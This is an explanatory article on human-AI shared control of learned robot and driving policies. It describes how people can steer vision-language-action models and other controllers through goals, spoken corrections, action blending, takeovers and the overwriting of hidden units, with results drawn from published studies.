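# Human-AI shared control: how a person can steer a learned policy while it acts

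## What shared control is and where a person can enter the loop

In shared control, a person and an automatic agent both influence what a machine does during one task. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) gives the usual short definition for robots, which is that the user and an assistive algorithm control the robot at the same time. For example, a powered wheelchair may adjust its driver's joystick commands to avoid a door frame. Many papers use "shared autonomy" to mean much the same thing.

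Shared control is older than learned controllers. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan introduced "supervisory control" of remote robots, in which a person sets intermediate goals and the machine reaches them by itself (recounted in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) then distinguished sharing control, where both parties are active at once, from trading it, where one is active at a time. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) formalized the blending of human and machine commands. In its formalism, the machine predicts what the user intends, and a rule called arbitration weighs that prediction against the user's own input.

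The automatic half of shared control is now often a large neural network instead of a hand-written controller, which gives a person new places to intervene.

### A policy and its decision loop

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. In a learned policy, the function is a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, either by making its outputs match recorded demonstrations or by rewarding success over many attempts. For a robot arm, the observation is typically one or two camera images plus the positions of the arm's joints, and the action is a short list of numbers. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of people steering robot arms, uses seven numbers: three shift the robot's hand, three rotate it and one controls the gripper.

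Between observation and action sit layers of units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before it into one number of its own, its activation, and passes that on. One pass through the network can therefore be written in two steps:

z = f(o, g)

a = h(z)

Here o is the observation, g a goal or instruction, z the activations and a the action. In each pass of this cycle, called the decision loop, the arm carries out a, the scene changes, and the cameras deliver a new o for the next pass. The weights inside f and h stay fixed while the policy runs, and only the values passing through the network change. The network can be divided into f and h after any layer, whichever is convenient, and z is the activations at that point. A software agent runs through the same loop more slowly, with the contents of a web page as o and a click or a line of text as a.

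Suppose g is "pick up the cup" and the cup stood on the right half of the table in every training demonstration. Now the cup is at the far left, beside a jug. The cup is clearly visible in the camera image, but the training data contains no similar image, and the arm reaches for the empty spot on the right. Engineers call such a situation out of distribution.

### Vision-language-action models and diffusion policies

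Most of the robot policies that people now try to steer are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet, and is then trained further to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that wrote robot actions as text tokens, and reports that most recent models have three to seven billion parameters. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) divides a typical VLA into a visual encoder, a backbone that processes image and text together, and an action head that decodes the backbone's hidden representations into actions. The two-step notation fits this design fairly well, with the encoder and backbone as f and the head as h. It fits π0, a widely used VLA, less well because π0's action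 module reads from the backbone at every layer, so the two cannot be separated at a single point.

In these models, h is often random, which matters for anyone who wants to intervene. A diffusion policy starts from pure noise and refines it in steps into an action. A flow policy similarly learns which way to move the noise at each step. Strictly, then, a = h(z, ε), where ε is the starting noise, and different noise can give a different action for the same scene. This randomness helps when demonstrations differ. If half of them pass a jug on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs the average will hit the jug, whereas a sampler can commit to one side.

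The other is the action chunk, a short run of future actions that the model predicts in one call. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes how the model takes in the latest camera images and a text prompt fixed for the whole task, refines a chunk of 10 to 50 actions in typically five to ten steps, and waits while the robot carries them out. π0 repeats this cycle about twice a second, and each call takes at most a tenth of a second. Between calls, the robot acts on an out-of-date observation.

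### Why anyone would steer a policy

Published failures are more severe than the cup example. Kadam and Parsa report results from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the scenes in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, succeed on more than 90% of the standard tasks but on none when the objects are moved slightly from their training positions. A newer model, π0.5, does better, but its success rate is still only 38% on one group of tasks. In a separate test, LIBERO-Plus, changing the camera angle or the arm's starting pose cuts success from about 95% to under 30%. High scores on the unaltered benchmark seem to depend a good deal on memorised layouts.

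Zhou and colleagues ran a test similar to the cup example, in which the arm had to put a packet of cream cheese in a basket. They moved the packet step by step away from its original place. At displacements of 15 cm or more, π0.5 alone succeeded in 22.9% of trials. When a person could add corrections from a gamepad, success averaged 94.4% under one rule for mixing the person's commands with the policy's and 93.3% under another. The people in this test were experts, so the results are better evidence of what steering can recover than of what a newcomer would achieve. They suggest that the policy could still grasp and lift the packet, and mostly needed help with where to move.

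A person can easily supply that piece because people have information that the policy lacks. Some of this information is perceptual. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022), a person guided a simulated four-legged robot around obstacles when the robot's inputs described only its own body. Other information is about the person's purpose. For example, if there are two cups on the table, only the person knows which one is theirs.

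Abbink and colleagues doubt that waiting for better policies solves the problem in general. They argue that full automation works where engineers can predict the environment accurately and can accept the consequences of a failure, as with a conveyor belt, and that some human control remains necessary elsewhere. They wrote in 2018, before any VLA existed, but the LIBERO-PRO results fit their argument.

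### Five ways into the loop

The notation shows a few places where a person can act while the policy runs. Let u be the person's command, in the same form as a, such as a movement commanded with a joystick.

1. Change g. The person replaces "pick up the cup" with "pick up the cup on the left, next to the jug", or marks the cup in the camera image if the policy accepts such goals. Everything downstream stays as it was, and the policy still works out every movement. This helps only if training tied the goal input to behaviour. In the LIBERO-Plus tests that Kadam and Parsa describe, many models largely ignored the instruction, and rewording it for such a model would leave the arm on the right side of the table.

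2. Overwrite z. The instruction and the image stay the same, but the person (or software acting on the person's choice) sets some activations to new values during the pass. If one unit's activation reliably goes with leftward motion, holding it high should swing the arm to the left; Li and colleagues' Policy Dissection is a method for finding such units. The person needs to know beforehand which numbers matter, and extreme values can put the network into a state that training never produced.

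3. Bias the sampling of a. A diffusion policy could produce many different reaches from the same z. The person points at the cup, and the sampler favours reaches that end near that point. The movement is still one that the policy generates, so it should keep the smoothness and the grasping technique that the policy learned. If the policy almost never produces a reach to the far left, the sampler has little to favour.

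4. Combine a with u. The policy's action points right and the joystick points left; the arm executes a mixture of the two, with weights set by the arbitration rule. Small corrections work well this way, because the policy goes on supplying the fine motion. When the two commands point in opposite directions with equal weight, they cancel and the hand stalls.

5. Replace a with u for a time. The person drives the hand to a spot above the cup and lets go of the stick, and the policy carries on from there. During the takeover the policy contributes nothing, so the person has to manage every movement that the interface allows.

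Further down the list, the person has more authority over the movement but, on the whole, less help from the policy in making it. Input at one entry point can also affect another. After a takeover, for example, the next observation shows the hand right above the cup, which may resemble the training data much more than the scene a few seconds earlier did. Zhou and colleagues similarly describe their method as having the person guide the arm to states from which the policy can resume, so the person need not finish the task by hand.

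The five methods also differ in the access they require. Changing g requires a text box or a touchscreen, and combining or replacing actions requires only the policy's final output. Overwriting z or biasing the sampler requires access to the running network, which a company may not provide if it offers its model only as a remote service.

The entry points also differ in how soon a person's input takes effect. In the simulated part of their user study, Zhou and colleagues ran the arm's control loop at 20 steps a second but called the policy only three times a second. A joystick command could alter the next step. A new instruction, a changed activation or a biased sample has no effect until the next policy call, which may be a third of a second away, plus the time the model needs to compute. That delay hardly matters when the arm is reaching for a cup on a table, but it does when the hand is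 about to knock over a jug.

### Where shared control begins and ends

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance without a policy, so the executed action is always u. At the other extreme, a person only watches a policy act. The watcher may understand that the arm is heading for the wrong side of the table, but nothing they do affects g, z or a. Sheridan's "supervisory control" involves more than watching, because the supervisor sets goals as the work proceeds, which changes g in the notation above.

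Human feedback during training alters the weights of f and h through a person's corrections or ratings, and the finished policy then runs by itself. Li and colleagues reserve "human-AI shared control" for a person inside the inference loop, who is present while the trained network computes its actions. An operator who grabs the joystick to save a failing reach is sharing control at that moment, and if engineers record the episode, they can also train on it afterwards. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a training method that learns from expert interventions of this kind, along with demonstrations and the robot's own attempts.

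Researchers disagree about whether takeovers count as shared control. Abbink and colleagues define shared control as a person and a robot "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This definition requires both to act at the same time, so it excludes traded control, such as when a person takes the stick for ten seconds and gives it back. Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use the term more broadly and include interventions and takeovers. The broader usage seems more practical for learned policies, since a takeover is a blend in which the person's command gets all the weight, and a single system can offer both takeovers and simultaneous control.

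The distinction still matters for design. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared the two arrangements on a simulated telepresence robot, which lets a user move around a distant place. In one condition, the user adjusted the robot's path with a joystick while the robot kept driving. In the other, the robot drove itself until the user pressed a button to take direct control. The study found similar outcomes for both, which is a reason not to assume that continuous sharing is better than switching.

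### The usual measures

Experiments in this field mostly report four numbers. One is success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, normally within a time limit. That limit can determine the result. When Zhou and colleagues tested an expert on CALVIN, a simulated tabletop kitchen, the expert completed 47.4% of subtasks by teleoperation under the standard limit and 86.8% when the limit was tripled.

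Completion time is how long a trial takes. Many studies average it over successful trials only, which can make a method that succeeds only on the easy ones look faster than it is. In the simulated tasks of Zhou and colleagues' user study, π0.5 alone succeeded in 8.3% of trials, compared with 44.0% for teleoperation, but its average completion time was shorter, at 13.3 seconds against 23.2.

NASA-TLX is a standard questionnaire on how demanding a person found a task, scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning less workload. On the physical robot in the same study, teleoperation averaged 53.8 and the takeover method 36.2.

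Intervention rate is the share of task time or control steps in which the person gives input. It is zero for a policy running alone and 100% for teleoperation. In the user study, it was 44.3% for takeovers on the physical robot. Someone who touches the joystick for a tenth of the task may still have had to watch the arm the whole time to know when to step in, so a low rate does not mean the person was free to do something else.

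## Goals, commands and spoken corrections as inputs to the policy

A person can change g, the goal or instruction, with little effort while the robot acts. Most of the work comes earlier, when engineers train the policy to respond to g.

### Goals and driving commands

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding success, normally uses a fixed reward, such as one point for lifting the cup. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning makes both the policy and the reward depend on a goal:

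a = π(o, g)

r(s, g) = 1 if the state s is close enough to g, otherwise 0

Here π is the whole policy (f and h together), and s is the state of the world after the action. Each training episode uses a new g, such as a random point on the table for the hand to reach. The goal has to appear in both lines because the network needs it as input to determine which point earns the reward, and could score just as well without using it if the reward didn't depend on it.

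Early in training, the hand rarely reaches the requested point, so there is almost no reward to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by storing failed attempts a second time, with the point the hand reached as the goal. If the hand was supposed to reach the left edge of the table but stopped in the middle, the attempt is still a good example of how to reach the middle. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) similarly labels robot recordings with the points and sketched paths a person would have used to request the motion that followed.

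Imitation learning has no reward, so the recordings must contain the goal. In driving, the camera image at a junction looks the same whether the driver is about to turn left or right, so a network that learns from images alone gets contradictory examples. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2018) added a command to each moment of the recordings: follow the lane, or turn left, turn right or go straight at the next junction. A passenger or a route planner could then give the same commands to the trained policy.

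"End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning" compares two ways of giving commands to a driving network. One feeds the command to the network as an extra input. The other gives the network a separate output branch for each command and uses the command to select the branch. The second design worked better in the paper's driving tests. A network can learn to ignore an extra input, but here the command always determines which branch controls the car. The drawback is that a person can only choose from a fixed set of commands, so they couldn't ask the car to park behind the van, for example.

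### Joysticks with learned meanings

A menu of commands is too coarse for someone who eats with the help of a robot arm, because they need continuous control. But the arm may have seven joints and the joystick only two axes. Commercial arms usually solve this by making the user keep switching between one mode that moves the hand sideways and forwards, another that moves it up and down, and a third that rotates it.

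Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, learned the meaning of the joystick from demonstrations instead. Their method trains two networks together:

c = E(o, a)

â = D(o, c)

The encoder E compresses the arm's full motion a into two numbers, c. The decoder D reconstructs the motion as â from c and the current observation. Training makes â as close to a as possible across the demonstrations. Because c is only two numbers, it has to capture the main ways in which the demonstrated motions differ. After training, engineers discard the encoder, and the joystick supplies c.

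The decoder is then a policy a = π(o, g), where g is the stick position. The action also depends on the observation o, so the same push might tilt a spoon when the arm is near a bowl and move the arm towards the bowl when it is farther away.

Losey and colleagues set three requirements for a usable mapping. Some sequence of joystick inputs should take the arm between any two states in the demonstrations, the same input should have similar effects in similar states, and a larger push should produce a larger change. In two user studies with feeding and cooking tasks, participants found the learned mapping easier and worked more efficiently with it than with the usual modes.

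The decoder can only produce motions similar to those it learned to reconstruct. If no demonstration reaches the far left of the table, there may be no stick position that sends the arm there. Precise control can also be difficult, so Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, added a second system that infers the user's goal and helps with the final approach.

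### Corrections in words

Language can express far more than two axes can. But an instruction such as "pack the bag" describes the whole task, whereas a person watching the robot usually wants to say something like "a bit to the left". Most systems for spoken correction therefore have two levels. A high-level module looks at the scene every few seconds and issues a short instruction, which a low-level policy turns into movement. A person's correction temporarily replaces the module's instruction.

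Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, built such a system for a robot with two arms. With l for the short instruction, their rule is:

a = π_low(o, l_user) during a correction

a = π_low(o, l_high) otherwise

The high-level module chooses a new instruction every four seconds. To intervene, the person says "stop" and then gives a correction, such as "move the sponge a little lower". The system also saves the correction with camera images starting two seconds before the intervention, to allow for human reaction time. Engineers later retrain the high-level module on these examples and leave the low-level policy unchanged.

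The team tested three long tasks, with 20 trials for each method. In one, the robot had to put a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag. Without corrections, it packed one item in 65% of trials, two in 20% and all three in none. Spoken corrections raised success by 25 to 50 percentage points at each stage, so the robot packed all three items in 25% to 50% of trials. The gains were 30 to 45 points for making trail mix and 15 to 25 points for cleaning a plate.

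After retraining, much of this gain remained without a person present. Success in bag packing was 20 to 45 points higher at each stage than before the corrections, and the high-level module began to issue corrections by itself, such as "open the gripper wider". The original training data also contained corrections, but the module rarely used them before retraining.

But the robot often failed even with a person correcting it. Shi and colleagues treat the person as a nearly ideal high-level module and conclude that the low-level policy limited performance. Telling a robot to rotate its gripper helps only if the robot can rotate it accurately. The operators had no background in robotics research, which suggests that ordinary users could give corrections. But operators had also recorded the demonstrations, so they probably knew which phrases worked.

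*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) works at a finer scale. Its model first predicts a short phrase for the next movement, such as "move arm forward", and then predicts the action from this phrase, the task and the camera image. A person can replace the phrase before the model predicts the action. How far and in which direction "forward" goes still depends on the scene.

A program wrote over 2,500 phrases for the training data by comparing the robot's recorded movements along nine dimensions, dropping the small ones and naming the rest in order of size. Human labellers had been less reliable, partly because the camera angle made them misjudge the direction of movement. Each phrase came from the motion itself, so it was a strong clue to the correct action, which made it easier for the policy to learn the connection between the two.

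Belkhale and colleagues report that the extra step improved performance by 15% over RT-2, the model they built on, across a varied set of tasks. With human corrections, success on the same tasks was nearly perfect. Retraining on the corrected phrases was also 50% better than a leading method that learns from teleoperated takeovers. The main drawback is that two predictions in sequence take twice as long as one, which is a problem for a model with 55 billion parameters, so one version predicts the phrase a step in advance. The vocabulary is also narrower than in *Yell At Your Robot*, where a person could ask the robot to use the sponge to open the bag wider.

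Neither system could do much with an indirect remark. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a vision-language model as the high-level module. The model can interpret a comment such as "that's not trash" and give the low-level policy a suitable instruction.

A recent example is π0.7, a successor to π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. A person can coach the robot through a new task one step at a time, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and then "open the air fryer". Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested this on loading an air fryer, unloading one and toasting a bagel. The robot data contained no recordings of these tasks, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. The robot couldn't do the tasks when told only their names, because they have many stages and last up to five minutes. Step-by-step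 coaching worked, and far better than with the company's earlier models, which mostly failed to follow the instructions.

The coaching sessions then became training data for a high-level module. On five new tasks, this module guided the robot about as well as the live coach had, and nobody had to teleoperate the robot to teach it. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot, compared with often above 90% for tasks in the training data.

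### What has to happen before training

All these systems need preparation before anyone speaks to the robot. For bag packing alone, Shi and colleagues recorded 1,170 demonstrations with 41,517 labelled segments and 1,054 different commands. Operators announced each skill into a microphone before performing it. They pressed one foot pedal for ordinary instructions and another for corrections, so that the team could remove the mistakes before each correction from the training data. They also watched early versions of the policy fail and recorded the corrections they wished they could have given.

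The later correction data, 2,028 segments for the same task, was much easier to collect because it needed only speech and camera images. But it could only train the high-level module on when to use skills the low-level policy already had.

Ordinary robot datasets lack this variety because their labels typically name only the task. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) identifies this as a major bottleneck, because a high-level model's correct reasoning about what the robot should do is useless if the low-level policy can't carry out the instruction. The paper therefore trains the low-level policy on instructions at several levels of detail.

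π0.7 extends the same idea beyond words. A prompt can contain the task, the current step, images of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and labels for speed, quality and mistakes. During training, the engineers randomly leave out parts of the prompt. They include goal images in only a quarter of examples, for instance, and remove all the speed and quality labels in 15%. The finished policy can therefore work with whichever parts a person or another program supplies.

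Leaving parts out also lets engineers amplify a label's effect. They compute the action with and without the label, then push the result further in the direction of the difference. Ai and colleagues do this with the speed and quality labels to improve performance on tasks that need dexterity. The technique only works on inputs that training has connected to behaviour.

The extra labels take work, but they can also help a model learn from demonstrations of mixed quality. In a laundry-folding experiment, Ai and colleagues trained models on progressively larger and lower-quality sets of demonstrations. Performance kept improving as the data grew when the labels were included, but could get worse without them, presumably because the model couldn't distinguish careful folding from sloppy folding.

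These methods are less useful for a policy that someone else has already trained. Zou and colleagues point out that adding a new kind of prompt often means retraining the policy or changing its architecture. Overwriting the policy's activations needs no retraining.

### When the policy ignores its input

Even a policy with a proper instruction input may not use it. Ai and colleagues explain that if the robot always did the same thing in a given scene during training, the scene alone predicts the action, so the model can learn to ignore the words. At Codevilla's junction, by contrast, the image alone does not determine the action.

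In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this in five VLAs and used a sixth policy, which takes no language input, as a control. In one set of experiments, they replaced the instruction with an empty string. The table compares two groups of tasks from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark from the previous section. In the object group, the robot moves various objects and the scene largely reveals the task. In the goal group, different tasks share one scene.

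| Policy | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, no instruction | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction for the object tasks, but almost always failed the goal tasks without it. Three other policies showed the same pattern less strongly. The fifth VLA, SmolVLA, was an exception. It succeeded in 89.2% of object episodes with the correct instruction and in none of 500 without one. So a policy doesn't always follow the scene rather than the instruction, and policies can differ greatly in how much they depend on language, even on the same tasks.

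How policies respond to wrong instructions is more worrying than how they respond to missing ones. When Grant and colleagues named the wrong object, X-VLA still completed the original object task in 60 to 90% of episodes. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. This is a serious failure for anyone who hopes to stop a robot by talking to it, although the sample is small.

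In another test with π0.5, changing the object's name made no significant difference to where the hand ended up. This seems slightly at odds with the goal tasks, where π0.5 must use some part of the instruction to succeed, but the rest of the instruction may have been enough to identify the task.

A simple classifier could tell from the late-layer activations which kind of prompt each of the five VLAs had received, with over 99% accuracy. Information about the prompt therefore reaches the late layers, but it often has little influence on the movement.

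To find out what drives the movement, Grant and colleagues recorded activations during one task and copied them into the network while it processed a different scene and instruction. With π0.5, the arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. A random change of the same size did not have this effect. The result was much weaker in SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%), so it doesn't generalize to all such models.

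Grant and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a physical arm, moving the target object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded place. With the copied activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on empty air if nothing was there. They conclude that these late layers encode a movement towards fixed coordinates, and they connect this with the failures on LIBERO-PRO. The physical test supports only part of that argument. It shows what the copied activations contain, but the same policy reached for the moved object when it used its own activations, so the test does not show that the policy as a whole ignores where objects are.

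Their language tests were limited to simple instructions, and the empty-prompt and wrong-object comparisons all took place in simulation, with policies fine-tuned on narrow sets of tasks. A policy with more varied training might well respond more to the words.

π0.7 provides some evidence that it can. Ai and colleagues asked it to do the opposite of what its training data contained, such as putting dishes in the trash and trash in the bin for dishes. It did much better than the company's earlier models. When they asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, after training only on the reverse, words alone were not enough. It also needed generated images of the intended result, so even in this model a familiar scene could still outweigh an instruction.

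It is unclear how far this reflects real flexibility. Grant and colleagues suggest that π0.7 may rely on a larger stock of memorised movements, but nobody has yet tested this with their methods. Ai and colleagues themselves acknowledge that, with such a large dataset, it is hard to say which tasks are new to the model.

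## Overwriting units inside a trained controller

A person can steer a policy even if it has no instruction input, by overwriting some of its activations, z, but needs to know which ones to change. Even a small controller has hundreds of units, and ordinary training doesn't label what any of them do.

Li and colleagues developed Policy Dissection to find suitable units. They took the idea from neuroscience experiments in which electrically stimulating different areas of a primate's motor cortex produced recognisable movements, so neuroscientists could map which area evokes which movement. Policy Dissection builds the same kind of map for a trained artificial network.

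### Matching units to movements

Li and colleagues first run the trained policy for five episodes and record every hidden unit's activation at each time step, along with motion attributes such as speed, heading and distance to the side of the road. Their main driving policy has two hidden layers of 256 units, so the recordings contain 512 activation series plus one series per attribute.

They then look for the unit that rises and falls at the same rhythm as a given attribute. They compare frequencies because comparing the raw series step by step would penalise a unit that changes slightly before the motion does, as a unit that causes the motion presumably would. A Fourier transform breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies and gives the strength and phase (position within the cycle) of each. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) does this separately for overlapping stretches of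 the recording, here 64 steps long and starting 16 steps apart, so it also preserves roughly when each rhythm occurred.

The squared strengths make up a spectrogram, which no longer contains the phase:

SG(d, ω | x) = |STFT(d, ω | x)|²

Here x is the recorded series, d the position of the stretch and ω the frequency. The discrepancy between unit i and attribute j is the distance between their spectrograms:

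Dis(i, j) = ‖SG(z_i) − SG(s_j)‖

For each attribute, the method picks the unit with the smallest average discrepancy over the five episodes. If a car weaves within its lane once every 40 steps, a unit with the same cycle length gets a low discrepancy, even if it peaks a few steps earlier. A unit with a 15-step cycle gets a high one. Li and colleagues call the chosen unit the attribute's motor primitive, borrowing a term for the building blocks of animal movement.

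One weakness is that the published equations do not put the two signals on a common scale. If speed varies by tens of kilometres an hour while the units' activity stays between −1 and 1, the unit with the strongest activity at roughly the right frequencies may have the smallest distance, even if a weaker unit follows the rhythm more closely.

The stimulation-evoked map then lists the motor primitives that produce each behaviour. Some behaviours need only one primitive, but to make Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, do a backflip, Li and colleagues combined the primitives for height, pitch and knee force. If the knees push unequally and make the robot roll sideways, a fourth primitive, for roll, can correct it. The team also set the end of the backflip by hand, because otherwise the robot would keep flipping.

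### Which way to push, and how hard

A matched unit might go with higher speed or with lower speed, and the spectrogram can't show which. Li and colleagues therefore go back to the phases. They find the attribute's dominant frequency, measure the phase gap between the unit and the attribute at that frequency, and average the gap over all stretches and episodes to get p. Then:

ρ = 1 − |2p| / π

v = c × ρ

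Here v is the value written into the unit, and c sets its strength.

When the unit and the speed rise and fall together, p = 0 and ρ = 1, so a positive value should make the car faster. When one peaks as the other reaches its lowest point, p = π and ρ = 1 − 2 = −1, so a negative value should make the car faster. When they are a quarter of a cycle apart, p = π/2 and ρ = 0, so the formula gives v = 0 for any c and doesn't indicate which sign would make the car faster.

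This quarter-cycle case may matter more than it first seems. Li and colleagues describe the effect of an overwritten unit on an attribute s as:

s(t₁) = s(t₀) + ∫ f(v) dt

The integral runs from t₀ to t₁, and f(v) is the rate at which the attribute changes, so writing a value into the speed unit works like pressing the accelerator. But if speed rises and falls in a smooth wave, acceleration peaks a quarter of a cycle earlier. A unit that perfectly controlled acceleration would therefore have a phase gap of π/2 from speed and a ρ of zero. Comparing units with the change in each attribute instead of its value would avoid this problem, and the paper does refer to the change at one point.

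The averaging can also give the wrong ρ. Gaps near +π and −π both mean that the unit and the attribute move in opposite directions, but they average to about zero, which gives ρ = 1. The conference version by Li and colleagues measures the gap at the frequency where the two spectrograms differ most, which seems an odd choice. The later version uses the attribute's dominant frequency.

Trial and error can make up for much of this. The team usually chose c by trying several values and watching whether the desired behaviour appeared, which would reveal a wrong sign. A feedback controller can also set c automatically from the difference between the target and the current state. But the more tuning a person does, the less evidence the final result provides about the formula.

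### From a key press to a lane change

A student project from the UCLA RL Course (2022) lists the final key assignments for the driving policy. The "a" key sets unit 1 in the first hidden layer to −8.5 for a left lane change. The "d" key sets the same unit to +7 for a right lane change, and the "s" key sets unit 249 to −20 to brake.

When a person presses "a", the program looks up the entry for a left lane change. On the next pass, the network computes the 256 activations of its first hidden layer from the sensor readings. The program replaces the activation of unit 1 with −8.5 and leaves the other 255 as they are. The second layer combines all 256 numbers, and the output layer turns the result into acceleration and steering, with the steering now shifted to the left. As the car moves and new sensor readings arrive, the program overwrites unit 1 on every pass until the person presses another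 key or a preset time runs out. The network then uses its own value for unit 1 again.

Throughout the lane change, information about other cars still reaches the action through the units the person has not overwritten. The main advantage of changing z instead of a is that the person only has to choose the manoeuvre, while the policy still produces each steering movement.

But the values are extreme. The driving policy uses the tanh function, which keeps every unit's output between −1 and 1. If the program writes −8.5 after this function, the second layer receives a number more than eight times as large in magnitude as any it received in training. If the program writes −8.5 before the function, tanh turns it into almost exactly −1, the edge of the normal range. Li and colleagues describe the step as overwriting the unit's output, which suggests that the program writes the value after tanh.

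### The driving test

Li and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They trained policies on 50 maps with about two other cars per map and no obstacles. The 20 test maps had about six cars each, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. The policies received 240 distance readings covering the car's surroundings, so they could detect a cone, but they had never had to avoid one in training.

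Five people with driving licences then helped two policies, trained with the common reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and SAC, through the test maps in two ways. In manual takeover, they steered and controlled the speed for the whole intervention. With Policy Dissection, they pressed a key at the start of the intervention. Each time step with a collision added one point of cost. Hitting a car or an obstacle did not end the drive, so a drive with crashes could still count as a success.

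| Who controls the car | Steps with human input | Cost per drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 405.57 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| PPO alone | none | 3.37 | 0.75 |
| PPO with manual takeover | 30.58 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| PPO with Policy Dissection | 2.55 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| SAC alone | none | 5.75 | 0.75 |
| SAC with manual takeover | 26.52 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| SAC with Policy Dissection | 2.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

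Both kinds of human help made a large difference. With PPO, Policy Dissection raised success from 0.75 to 0.95 and reduced cost from 3.37 to 0.05, or about one collision step in 20 drives. Manual takeover had a success rate of 0.90, which on 20 maps means reaching the destination on only one fewer than Policy Dissection. With SAC, manual takeover was safer, with a cost of 0.42 against 0.80, although results varied considerably between repetitions. So the experiment doesn't show that steering through the units is generally safer than manual takeover.

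Policy Dissection's clearest advantage is that it reduces human input, from 30.58 steps to 2.55 with PPO. But this measure counts only the steps in which the person presses a key or operates the controls. In a manual takeover, that includes every step of the manoeuvre. With Policy Dissection, the overwritten value stays in place after the key press, so the intervention lasts much longer than the steps counted. Like any intervention rate, the measure also leaves out the time the person spends watching the road.

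A fairer comparison for the number of key presses would be a key that triggers a hand-coded lane change without changing the network. Such a key would also require very little input, but Li and colleagues did not test one, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from overwriting units and how much from giving people one key for a whole manoeuvre.

Li and colleagues also tried two other PPO networks, one with six hidden layers and one with a different activation function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With Policy Dissection, these reached success rates of 0.90 and 0.88, with costs of 0.48 and 0.35 and nearly twice as much human input as the main network. They conclude that the method does not depend on the architecture. It worked on all three networks, but the results were somewhat worse on these two, and the paper gives no scores for them without human help.

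The student project was a small independent check on three maps, using Li and colleagues' code. The PPO policy reached its destination on every map with or without human help, but the cost fell from 17, 8 and 1 to zero when a person used the keys. Three maps are too few to estimate reliably how often the method works.

### Robots that only learned to walk forward

Driving policies already change lanes and brake in ordinary traffic, so a harder test is whether overwriting units can produce behaviour that a policy never needed in training. Li and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to walk forward over bumpy ground as fast as possible. They then tested it on ground full of obstacles, although its input was 84 numbers describing its orientation, joint angles and joint torques, with nothing about its surroundings.

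On its own, the robot covered an average distance of 6.55 before the episode ended. With a person steering through the units for turning and speed, it covered 16.94. Another policy, trained with depth images on the obstacle course, covered 18.64, but its results varied more (a standard deviation of 6.45, compared with 3.08 for the steered robot), so the small gap is weak evidence that it is better. The person could see the obstacles for the steered robot, but this helped only because the walking policy could turn, which its training had never directly rewarded.

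Some participants found the legged robot harder to work with than the car. A sudden stop could tip it over if it was leaning forward while going downhill, and people who knew little about walking robots did not always anticipate this. Li and colleagues had added a pitch primitive to the stop command to counter forward flips.

They also measured how precisely the method can steer ANYmal-C, a simulated four-legged robot whose policy already accepted turning commands. They set the command input to zero and let a feedback controller adjust the turning unit instead. The robot followed a target heading about as accurately as with the normal command, but responded slightly more slowly. However, this policy had learned to turn on command (the goal-conditioned training described earlier), so it needed some internal signal for turning. A policy that has only learned to walk forward may not contain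 a turning signal this precise.

All the experiments took place in simulation, and the other results are demonstrations without success rates. People guided Cassie through a parkour course by making it crouch, jump and sidestep, although training had rewarded only forward movement. A two-legged walker hopped on one leg when the team suppressed the knee torque of the other leg, and another walker stood up from the splits, where it would normally get stuck. For these simpler robots, the team used the best policy from five training runs, so the demonstrations don't show how often a trained policy has such skills.

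### From a shared rhythm to control

Policy Dissection depends on the hypothesis that the unit whose rhythm most closely matches an attribute's also controls that attribute. Li and colleagues argue that the driving experiment shows causation as well as correlation. They are partly right, because if setting unit 249 to −20 reliably slows the car, then changing that unit causes braking, at least at that value. Such an intervention is stronger evidence than a similarity between two curves.

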